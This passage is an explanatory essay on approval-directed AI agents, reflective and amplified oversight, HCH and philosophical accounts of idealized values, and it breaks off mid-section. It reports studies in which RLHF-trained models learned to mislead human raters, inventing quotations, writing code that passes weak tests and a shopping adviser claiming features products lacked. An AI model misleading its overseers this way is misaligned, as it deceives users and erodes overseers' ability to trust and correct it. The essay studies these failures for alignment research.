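# Approval of a reflective or amplified overseer: making an AI act on what its overseer would endorse with more thought and help

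## What is an approval-directed agent, and why is the immediate human's approval not enough?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how a particular person, its overseer, would rate each action it could take, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, which looks for ways to build capable AI systems that do what people intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed such agents in 2014 as an alternative to giving a machine a goal and letting it work out how to reach it.

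A person who rates the actions of a very capable machine will often fail to understand them, so a machine that follows his ratings will do what looks good to him, whether or not it is good. Christiano and others therefore proposed replacing the person's immediate ratings with the ones he would give after long thought, or with help from copies of the machine. The main question in later work is whether these ratings still express what he originally wanted.

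### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's essay, which Arbital's *Approval directed agents* reproduces, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action *a* with the highest expected rating, E[R(*a*)]. Here R(*a*) is Hugh's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure of, including what Hugh would answer. Hugh normally doesn't rate any actions because Arthur predicts his ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many agents and spend his own time elsewhere.

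A goal-directed agent picks the action that maximizes E[U(outcome)], where U scores the states of the world that might result. The two rules often recommend the same action, since Hugh will usually rate an action by the consequences he expects. They can differ when the agent foresees a consequence that Hugh would miss. A goal-directed agent would take that consequence into account, but Arthur wouldn't, because it wouldn't affect Hugh's rating.

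How a programmer would obtain R(*a*) depends on the kind of system available. If the system answers questions in ordinary language, the programmer could ask it, for each action, what rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. If the system only learns from examples, Hugh would have to rate some actions himself, and the system would generalize to the rest. Christiano was less comfortable with this second case, which more closely resembles how developers now train AI models. A recent training method called MONA stays close to his idea. In an interview on AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, David Lindner agreed with a description of MONA in which each step earns one reward for its immediate result and another for how much sense people think the action makes in the long term.

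### What the design is meant to gain

Christiano claimed that directing an agent by approval has two main advantages over giving it a goal. The first is that designers have to settle less in advance. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake on its own, and the same is true of mistakes in subtler choices, such as its decision theory or its starting assumptions about the world. When an approval-directed agent meets a case its designers didn't foresee, it does what the overseer would most approve of. It can also look for flaws in its own design, if the overseer would approve, and can change who or what oversees it.

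The second advantage is that an approval-directed agent fails more mildly. Christiano imagined an apathetic Hugh, who looks at proposed actions only superficially before rating them. Arthur would then merely be lackadaisical, and people would soon notice, unless Hugh had gone out of his way to approve of actions that hid the problem. A machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might pursue that goal hard and hide the problem from its users. The failure is also mild if Arthur is smarter than anyone expected. Some of its intelligence goes to waste, and its designers can fix that by trial and error.

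Christiano allowed for exceptions. If the designers accidentally specified the wrong overseer, and that overseer was rational, it would approve of actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the bug and fix it. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably not produce a different mind as intelligent as Hugh. A more ordinary problem is that Hugh might rate some bad actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximizes his approval might find exactly those actions. Christiano suggested making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings unless Hugh approved of the search. One of his biggest open concerns was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that way without goals developing inside it.

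The apathetic Hugh is therefore an easy case, because his ratings carry little information and an agent that follows them gets little done. An overseer whose mistakes follow a pattern is a harder case. If he reliably prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, an agent that follows his ratings will choose the confident wrong answer.

### The ceiling

Even if Hugh is honest and attentive, Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so its decisions can be no better than those of the less capable of the two. Suppose Hugh is a weak chess player and Arthur a strong one. Arthur may find a strong sacrifice whose benefit appears ten moves later, but if Hugh would rate it a blunder, Arthur will play a move that looks better to Hugh, no matter how deeply Arthur can calculate.

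Christiano's essay on Arbital gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an assistant when he could choose the moves himself. One is convenience, since the rating is hypothetical and takes none of Hugh's time. The others are ways to raise the limit on how well Arthur can play, by changing the hypothetical Hugh or what he rates. The hypothetical Hugh can think about a decision for much longer than the real one could. He can also rate each of Arthur's choices about which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move, and a machine that makes billions of sound small choices a second can play far better than the person who would have endorsed each of them. And he can have resources that the real Hugh lacks, such as powerful computers, assistants or knowledge of how things turned out.

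### The bridge

How Hugh uses the scale also matters, as Christiano showed with an example. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0.

The best action earns a rating of 1, which means crossing if the bridge is sound and staying put if it will collapse. Arthur does not know whether the bridge will hold, so it averages over both cases and gets an expected rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put. It drives across, accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster to avoid a delay. Hugh would never endorse that trade. His ratings led to it because they recorded which action was better but not by how much.

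Christiano suggested two fixes and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can make his ratings reflect how bad each result would be, giving a terrible mark for driving onto a bridge that collapses and deducting a little for needless caution. He can also rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, giving a high mark for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. The table shows all three ways of rating, with 0.995 as an illustrative mark for staying put under graded ratings.

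| How Hugh rates | Crossing, if the bridge is sound | Crossing, if it collapses | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of staying put | What Arthur does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for any other | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| Graded by how bad the result is | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Stays put |
| By what Arthur knew at the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stays put |

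The first two rows give the same marks for crossing and differ only in the mark for caution. Arthur will stay off the bridge as long as the deduction for caution is smaller than 0.01. Rating Arthur by what it knew is more work for Hugh, because he has to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered. That is easy with a bridge but much harder when the action is a ten-thousand-line program.

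### People approve of wrong answers

Both repairs assume that Hugh can tell good results from bad ones. Most of the evidence that unaided people often can't do this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. People rate outputs, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs the reward model scores highly. RLHF is the closest thing in practice to an agent directed by immediate approval, meaning the rating an unaided human gives now, with ordinary time and knowledge.

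The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for the chosen answer, and to write programs. Then 35 readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. When the reward model for the story task was trained on human judgments of that task, the readers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers from before training and 65.1% of those from after, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model invented more convincing quotations, and its faulty programs passed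 the few tests that the students wrote.

Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*,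 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real people under time pressure cannot check a long text either, and that truncation is common in practice.

Both sides have a point. The experiment shows only what an agent learns from approval when it cannot find the truth and the rater cannot check for it. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

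Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this defect in *RLHS*, because their model had the facts. They trained shopping advisers that could see the features of three products, which were hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulation of what happened next, for instance that the television did not have the resolution the customer needed. The researchers then had 200 people use one adviser or the other, rate it immediately, and rate it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

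The two advisers received similar immediate ratings, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on such ratings and 3.69 for the other. In hindsight, the first adviser's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 0.64 for the first adviser and 0.23 for the second. Each customer's outcome was scored as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The first adviser's customers averaged −0.16 and the second's averaged 0.43. The first adviser had learned to claim features that the products did not have.

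A large language model playing the customer gave the ratings used in training, so the study is only indirect evidence of what a model would learn from human ratings. But the 200 customers were real people, and their immediate approval could not distinguish an honest adviser from one that misled them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how well people judge AI answers, without training a model. High-school graduates each saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance examination, with an AI model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct verdict. There were five groups of 25 people, which differed in what they saw alongside the answer. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. The rate was 58.0% for those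 who also saw an argument for the answer, 54.0% for those who saw the model's own reasoning, and 46.9% for those who saw arguments on both sides. The groups are too small to rank the explanations firmly, since a gap of seven points is about one standard error. The low accuracy across groups is hard to dismiss, though, as no group judged much more than 60% of the answers correctly and guessing would have got half right.

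As in the chess example, the real overseers' competence limited how well they could judge. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80.0% of the cases correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve the problem.

### More time, or more help

Some of these errors come from haste. Wen and colleagues gave their judges three minutes to answer a question about a story several thousand words long, while the answer key came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. The natural remedy for errors caused by haste is reflective approval, the rating the same person would give after thinking about the action at length. Christiano built it into his definition from the start, though he also worried that long thought might change what the person cares about.

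More time to think would do little for the shopper who cannot see the product's features, and the graduate facing an advanced physics problem might need years of it. Both need information or skill from somewhere else. Christiano already suggested in his essay that Arthur could advise Hugh while Hugh rates actions, and that one approval-directed system could help oversee a more powerful successor. An overseer with this kind of help is called an amplified overseer. It consists of the human and several copies of the current agent, which answer his questions while he decides what rating to give.

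## What would an overseer approve after long reflection, and is there one answer?

To predict Hugh's reflective approval, Arthur needs a description of how long the imagined Hugh thinks, what he has to work with, and what may happen to him while he thinks. Christiano considered several ways to provide this description, which differ in how much they leave Arthur to interpret.

### Ways to specify the reflection

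If a programmer can ask Arthur in ordinary language what Hugh would say after a few hours, the programmer can specify a more capable overseer just by changing the wording. "A few hours" can become "a year", and "Hugh" can become "Hugh and his colleagues". The drawback is that the programmer has to rely on Arthur's interpretation of the words.

A participant in a forum discussion of approval-directed agents objected that designers have to specify what "considered it at length" means, or have the agent learn it, and also need a model of the present Hugh as a starting point. This isn't obviously easier than learning a person's values from his behaviour. Another participant replied that the agent only has to predict what Hugh would say, and that an agent with a slightly wrong prediction should just perform a little worse. That reply is fair for small errors in predicting a short reflection, because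 Hugh can sometimes do the thinking and compare his conclusion with the prediction. But if Arthur has misunderstood what kind of long reflection Hugh wants, no later rating will reveal the mistake.

At the opposite extreme, Arthur might handle only exact statements, for example that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had already attempted a definition that precise. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find it out. Christiano wanted to define a utility function U, which scores every possible world. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he summarizes U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The 2012 definition specifies that process roughly as follows.

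1. Isolate a person and record in detail how he responds to what he sees and hears. Define him mathematically as the simplest model that fits the records.
2. Define a virtual environment for the model, with enormously powerful computers and time for centuries of reflection.
3. Let the modelled person use all this as he sees fit. He could, for instance, simulate a whole society to carry on the inquiry.
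4. Let his final output determine U.

An AI that reasons well about mathematics could estimate the computation's result without anyone running it, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes lie below a huge number without listing them. The computation can also end in a rating of a single action, in which case it defines reflective approval.

Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI, and he said readers wouldn't want to run an AI on this goal, but that a precise definition at least allows concrete objections.

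*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal and raises two objections. The first is that indirect approaches only postpone the problem. The second is that Christiano assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, which may appeal mainly because it is the easiest ethics to give a computer. Christiano's answer to the first objection was that people who face a possible catastrophe should work on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. The second has less force against approval-directed agents, since Hugh, the overseer, may rate an action badly because it breaks a promise.

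Christiano gave a more compact definition in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be an oracle that immediately answers any question, and let R[J] be the answers Hugh would write if he had a few days for each question and could consult J as often as he liked. J is Hugh's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning a few more days of work with J would not change any of its answers. Christiano later developed this into HCH, a model of a person who can consult copies of himself.

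Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J's answers can be random, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether some method of moral reasoning is sound, and the oracle answers yes with probability *p*. If Hugh always repeats the oracle's answer, he also says yes with probability *p*, so every value of *p* from 0 to 1 fits the definition. Now suppose that one time in five he works the question out for himself and says yes with probability 0.9, and otherwise repeats the oracle's answer. His overall probability of saying yes is 0.8*p* + 0.2 × 0.9, which equals *p* only when *p* is 0.9. However often Hugh thinks for himself, as long as he sometimes does, the only value of *p* that fits is his probability of saying yes when he does so.

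Christiano's example of a bad solution is an answer that makes whoever reads it give the same answer to every other question. He thought careful scrutiny could catch such cases. If it couldn't, he would restrict Hugh to questions that never lead back to themselves.

The same essay explains how a machine could learn J from examples. A predictor uses a log of earlier questions and answers to predict the next answer. The machine uses that prediction in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% Hugh spends his few days on the question and his answer goes into the log. If the machine generates the training questions at random, nearly all of them will be gibberish, and a predictor that gets 99.999% of them right could still be wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano's solution was to have the predictor also predict which questions Hugh will ask the oracle while he works, and to train it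 on those questions.

This method needs examples of Hugh's finished reflection, so it works for a few days of thought but not for a few centuries. For reflections longer than Hugh can carry out, Arthur would have to extrapolate from shorter ones.

### What long thought might do to Hugh

Christiano lists changes in the overseer's motives among the possible problems with approval-directed agents. He wrote that if he thought about a question for a very long time, he might arrive at a surprising answer, and that thinking harder might itself change his priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

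He considered this problem particularly severe for his 2012 definition and much less severe for approval-directed agents. The person in the 2012 definition would be right if he concluded that he was in a simulation, since he is a model of a brain in a virtual room. Once he realized this, he might start to wonder who was going to use his answer and what he could get them to do with it, and his answer would then no longer be a judgment about the question.

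Christiano responded by making the reflection short and ordinary. Arthur can predict what Hugh would say "after a few hours", perhaps spent at his desk under completely normal conditions. Hugh's values and beliefs are unlikely to drift far in that time. A short reflection is also easier to predict and gives him less time to pursue a line of thought that nobody anticipated. More powerful agents will need more powerful and perhaps stranger overseers, but designers can introduce these overseers gradually. Small changes are easier to predict than large ones, and increasingly capable assistants can help with each change.

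A short reflection protects Hugh's values, but a few hours will not teach him the physics he would need to judge an advanced problem. Lengthening the reflection step by step is supposed to make him competent while still protecting his values. Christiano expected the overseer to become wiser and better informed while his values stayed the same. Philosophers have argued since before Christiano's proposal about whether a person's values can stay the same while he learns everything relevant to them.

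### The fully informed adviser

Peter Railton gave one of the best-known accounts of this kind in 1986. On his view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasoned without mistakes. *Moral Realism* describes a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Philosophers call this a full-information account. It is one of the ideal preference theories, which *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommended as a basis for the values of AI systems.

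Lonnie only has to learn a fact about his body, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that the account fails when a person has to compare whole lives. To know what a life is like, the idealized person may have to live it, and some lives depend on ignorance of the others. Someone who remembers a thousand other ways of living can't experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else does. Sobel considered giving the idealized person amnesia before each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubted that someone flooded with those memories would be a reliable judge. Such a person might also see his actual self much as we would see a life after severe brain damage, and think him better off dead.

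Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person can appreciate some lives only if he has a certain character, with its own sensitivities and concerns, and no single character could appreciate them all. Even if we could change someone enough to appreciate them all, Rosati asked, why should the actual person accept the verdict of whoever resulted?

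Railton's account contains part of a reply. He asks what the informed person would want to want if he were in the actual person's position, not what he wants for himself. A wine expert who no longer enjoys cheap wine can still recommend it to a friend who does. Defenders can also answer the point about being better off dead by requiring the adviser to care about the person he advises. That helps, but an adviser who wants what is good for Lonnie needs some idea of what that is, which the account was supposed to explain. Defenders can respond to Sobel's point about incompatible lives by giving the adviser far greater powers of memory and comparison than a human has, but this makes Rosati's question about authority harder to answer.

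In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith, and it tells him that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake by comparison. It may have understood something he would treasure if he could grasp it, or its values may have become alien to him. If his values are just whatever he would value after idealization, he can't use them to check whether the idealization went well.

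Someone therefore has to choose which idealization to use. Carlsmith argues that full information doesn't settle the choice, because facts alone don't determine how much weight a person should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. The person's present preferences about how to reflect may also conflict with each other or be mistaken. For instance, the person might favour a process that locks in their ignorance. Asking what they would prefer after idealization is circular, and it is also too easy a test, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing.

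Defenders of idealization can hope that the reasonable procedures all give the same answer. Michael Smith relied on such convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he argued that what we have reason to do depends on what we would all want if we were fully rational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he now thinks he was wrong about what opens our basic desires to reasoned criticism, and looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

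Carlsmith also offers the defenders a more modest position, which is to accept some disagreement among the idealized selves. His plausible idealized selves can rule out many bad choices while disagreeing about the best one. He expects, for example, that hardly any of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. He concludes that a person can decide how much authority to give his hypothetical selves, but cannot learn from them how much they deserve. For an approval-directed agent, this means that the real Hugh has to choose the kind of reflection before Arthur can predict its result.

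### The same arguments in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that an idealized person's conclusions could depend on the order in which he learns things. This can happen without any factual or logical mistake. Suppose Hugh wants Arthur to give away a fortune, either to a hospital in his home town or to a charity that distributes malaria nets abroad. Hugh rates the choice from −10 (firmly for the hospital) to +10 (firmly for the nets) and starts at 0.

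Hugh will hear two arguments. The argument from impartiality is that a life matters equally wherever it is, and that attachment to a place is a bias to correct. The argument from attachment is that ties to particular people and places are part of what makes life worth living, and that one should distrust abstract reasoning that overrides them. Each argument would move Hugh by four points if he gave it full weight. But each also gives him a reason to discount the other, so he gives whichever he hears second only a quarter of its full weight.

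| Order | After one argument | After both | What Hugh approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality, then attachment | +4 | +3 | Malaria nets |
| Attachment, then impartiality | −4 | −3 | The hospital |

Both versions of Hugh have heard the same arguments, and each can explain why the other went wrong. More reflection drives them further apart. If each reconsiders both arguments with the weights he now gives them, he moves another three points in his own direction, and after four rounds they are at opposite ends of the scale.

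The order matters here because the arguments are partly about how to reason. If Hugh always gave both arguments full weight, he would end at 0 in either order. The order also wouldn't matter to a reasoner who updates on fixed evidence by Bayes' rule, because multiplying the same factors in a different order gives the same product. A few hours of thought about whether a bridge is safe will involve few arguments about how to reason, but centuries of thought about what is worth wanting will involve many.

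Designers could have Arthur predict what Hugh would say after hearing the arguments in each order, and average the results. In this example the average is 0, which leaves Arthur with no recommendation. This approach also assumes that averaging is the right method, when Hugh might prefer to have the two versions of himself argue it out or to trust whichever he finds wiser. Proposals to idealize a person through a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral views bargain and vote, have the same problem, because somebody has to choose the voting rules.

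### Distortion or a change of mind

Most people hope to change some of their views by thinking, so a difference between the reflective Hugh and the present one does not show that anything went wrong. A distortion here means a difference between what an agent's training makes it do and what the original overseer intends. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates acceptable changes of view from unacceptable ones by making what is right depend on what we would decide after hearing more arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". That condition still requires an explanation of which arguments count as hacking.

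Cases like Lonnie's are easy, since he wants to feel better and is wrong about what will help. A change in what someone wants for its own sake is harder to judge. One possible test Carlsmith discusses is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could have talked Hugh into anything, being persuaded gives Hugh no evidence about this particular conclusion. But people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing, even though it would fail the test. Some manipulation may also pass the test because it works only through its particular content.

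Another of Carlsmith's cases is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. Hugh, an altruist, learns that it would do the same to him. He now regards that change as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would regard it as insight. An approval-directed agent has a reason to follow Hugh's judgment from before he reads it, because the agent is supposed to carry out the original overseer's intent. But the same rule would have let a slaveholder's son refuse to read an abolitionist pamphlet because it would change his mind.

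A better rule is for the present Hugh to approve kinds of reflection without vetting their conclusions. He might accept reading widely, talking to critics and sleeping on a decision, and rule out drugs, exhaustion and messages designed to exploit his weaknesses. A change in his views would then be legitimate if it came from a process he had accepted knowing the risks, and a distortion if it came from one he would have refused. This would protect the slaveholder's son if he cared about hearing critics, and let Hugh decide in advance about books like the novel.

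The rule still does not settle every case. Hugh may not object to hearing the arguments about the hospital and the malaria nets in either order. If so, neither verdict is a distortion, and his original intent does not determine which charity should get the money.

### Is approval at each step enough?

Christiano expected that making the overseer and the agent more capable together would converge to the desired limit. He claimed this requires only that simple overseers approve of more powerful ones and can recognize appropriate improvements.

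Approval alone is easy to get, since the egoist approves of the egoist he will be tomorrow, and both versions of Hugh in the charity example approve of their own further reflection. The outcome of reflection therefore depends almost entirely on whether overseers recognize improvements. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano argued that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than his first reaction, because he would not know what to ask the oracle. Christiano thought there was a good chance that adults with a few days to think have passed a threshold the child has not, because they know to ask how to approach a question. If there is no such threshold, a wiser being might see our considered judgment as we see the child's, but Christiano thought it would still be much wiser than our present judgment.

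An overseer who can recognize small improvements may still not foresee where they lead. Suppose each overseer accepts a successor whose views differ from his own by at most one point on a ten-point scale. After eight steps, the views could have moved eight points, even though an overseer approved each step. The first overseer might have rejected the last one if they had met at the start. We couldn't tell from the record of approvals whether the overseers had learned a lot or their values had drifted.

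To converge on a single answer, reflection must also bring different starting points closer together, which Christiano's two conditions don't require. When Hugh thought for himself one time in five about a method of moral reasoning, each round of reflection shrank any difference between two possible oracles by a fifth, so only one answer was possible. In the charity example, each round widened the difference. Whether real reflection on values narrows or widens differences is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject.

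In a later reply to Carlsmith, Christiano claimed less. He agreed that a person's idealized judgment does not really work as a definition of what is good, but still thought it useful to people who are badly placed to work out what is good themselves, for instance because they are busy fending off a catastrophe. He hoped they could proceed in small steps, using the judgment reached at each step to approve the next. He wrote that once the most urgent problems were dealt with, they would soon face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. He also conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, because a person is not a single coherent entity and different ways of reflecting may favour different sides of them.

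For many of Arthur's decisions, it hardly matters which way Hugh's reflection would go. Every plausible version of Hugh would keep the car off a bridge that might collapse, and would want a program to do what its user asked for. These versions would disagree about how to spend a fortune or what sort of future to aim for, and on those questions a few hours of thought by Hugh would give Arthur little more than Hugh's present opinion.

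## How can copies of an agent help its overseer judge it?

Suppose Arthur proposes to sign a forty-page contract for Hugh. A few more hours of thought won't make Hugh a lawyer, and years of legal study might change him in other ways too. In December 2014 Christiano suggested that Hugh could get help more quickly by asking Arthur questions while deciding how to rate the contract.

If Arthur, the agent, helps Hugh, the overseer, judge Arthur's own actions, the help may be biased. Christiano answered that Hugh also oversees the copy of Arthur that answers his questions, and can have Arthur's help with that too.

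### Approval-directed bootstrapping

Christiano defined the rating of an action *a* as the answer Hugh would give if, instead of letting Arthur take *a*, someone asked Hugh, "How do you rate action *a*?" Hugh can use anything he likes to answer, including Arthur.

1. Arthur considers action *a* and predicts how Hugh would rate it.
2. The Hugh in this prediction may ask Arthur questions about *a* before he gives his rating.
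3. Answering a question is also an action, so Arthur gives the answer that it expects Hugh to rate highest.
4. The Hugh who rates that answer may ask Arthur further questions, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

This defines the whole chain before Arthur acts, but nobody has to carry it out. Arthur learns from examples to predict Hugh's ratings directly. Each time Arthur proposes an action, the system has a small probability of actually asking Hugh, who then consults the real Arthur and gives a rating, which goes into the training data. If Arthur takes 10,000 actions a day and the probability is one in a thousand, Hugh has about ten actions a day to rate and can spend half an hour on each. Some of the ten will be answers Arthur gave to Hugh's own questions.

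An untrained Arthur gives useless answers, so Hugh's first ratings are just his immediate approval. Arthur learns from them and becomes slightly useful. With its help, Hugh gives slightly better ratings, and Arthur learns from those too. Christiano thought this could continue until Arthur was limited by the available technology rather than by Hugh's competence. He assumed that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one if it takes long enough. Copies of Arthur provide much of that extra time, because Hugh can collect many answers from them before he rates a single action.

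### A contract, two levels down

Say Hugh runs a bakery and pays $2,000 a month for flour. A mill offers him a three-year contract at $1,800 a month, and Arthur proposes to sign it. Hugh can't follow the contract's forty pages of legal terms, so he asks one copy of Arthur how much it would save him and another what would happen if he left early.

The saving is $200 a month for 36 months, or $7,200. The question about leaving is harder. The copy of Arthur that receives it considers replying that Hugh can leave with 90 days' notice, which is the rule in clause 14. To choose a reply, the copy has to predict how Hugh would rate this reply, which starts the second level.

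The Hugh on the second level sees only the question about leaving and the proposed reply. He asks which clauses deal with ending the contract, and a copy of Arthur lists clauses 14 and 31. He asks what clause 31 requires, and another copy answers that a customer who leaves early must pay half of the remaining price. Hugh can check this by reading one paragraph. He rates the proposed reply at 0.1 because it mentions the 90 days' notice but not the fee, and would give 0.9 to a reply that mentioned both. The copy of Arthur on the first level therefore mentions the fee.

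Back at the top, Hugh thinks he has a one-in-three chance of moving away after a year. He would have saved $2,400 by then, but he would owe half of 24 payments of $1,800, or $21,600. On average, signing would lose him $1,600. Without clause 31, it would gain him $5,600. Hugh rates signing at 0.2 and asking the mill to remove clause 31 at 0.9, so Arthur writes to the mill.

The example works because the Hugh on the second level thought to ask about other clauses. If he had asked only whether clause 14 allows him to leave with 90 days' notice, the misleading reply would have received a high rating, and Arthur would have signed. Hugh can also ask Arthur what questions to ask, but then he relies on Arthur for the questions as well as the answers.

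Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones and combining the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a larger example, in which a human compares two designs for a city's transit system by asking about their usefulness, cost and risks. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits again into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one would differ. Combining the answers takes value judgments as well as facts. Someone has to decide how much a cost today matters compared with one in twenty years, just as Hugh had to decide how much risk his bakery could bear. Christiano and colleagues hoped the agent would learn such judgments from the human while it learned to make good decisions.

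### Humans consulting HCH

In the bakery example, the copies are of Arthur, who might be wrong about Hugh. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, Christiano removes that source of error by imagining a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgment then available, though he said it had plenty of problems.

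Nobody can build HCH, because no machine imitates a person perfectly. Christiano therefore defined versions that use an imperfect learning system instead.

| Version | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| HCH | What Hugh would answer after consulting HCH |
| HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P | P's prediction of what Hugh would answer after consulting HCHᴾ |
| max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement learner A | The answer A finds when it tries to get the best evaluation from Hugh, who can consult max-HCHᴬ |

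In HCHᴾ, P only ever guesses how one Hugh would answer one question after reading other answers that P has guessed. This differs from predicting HCH, which would require P to guess the final output of the whole ideal tree of Hughs. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to give worse predictions in general, but it is much easier to implement.

*Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives a small example of how a direct prediction can differ from the answer of a tree built from predictions. Suppose P knows that Hugh trusts exactly one of two mills, but not which one. If asked how many Hugh trusts, P can answer "one" with certainty. But a tree built from P's guesses has a separate question for each mill. P's imitation of Hugh says yes with probability one half, independently for each mill, so the total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The combined answer is wrong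 half the time, even though each guess is as good as P's knowledge allows.

Training can't easily fix this. If the trainers observe Hugh answering one question at a time, they can't tell whether P's guesses are consistent with each other. Testing several questions at once takes more work, and a large tree depends on the consistency of far more answers than anyone could test together. For this reason, *Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives up on predicting HCH itself and argues that the tree of guesses is useful in its own right. We can think of the tree as a team of Hugh's clones with slightly different personalities, who might disagree about their favourite colour but could still work together. According to the same post, Christiano was also optimistic about such a tree and pessimistic about predicting HCH with all its correlations.

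The same gap exists for the reinforcement learner. An agent could try to choose the action that HCH would score highest, which would make it an approval-directed agent with an ideal overseer. In an earlier version of *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano judged that such an agent would be much more likely than max-HCHᴬ to act well. But nobody can run HCH to get its scores, so ordinary training methods have no feedback to use. Scores from a real Hugh with real assistants are enough to train max-HCHᴬ.

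No version can be more capable than the predictor or learner it uses. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner's abilities, but that HCHᴾ probably could not match its predictor's. He was also unsure whether these systems would keep reflecting Hugh's judgment. If Hugh is guarded and refuses to rely on answers he can't follow, the system is more likely to serve his interests but will be less capable. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could get a system that is capable and also serves their interests.

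### When does the recursion have one answer?

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so the definition might not settle what HCH would answer. Commenters on Christiano's post asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh handles a question by asking the machine the same question, the copy of Hugh that the machine imitates does the same, and so on forever, without any copy working on the question.

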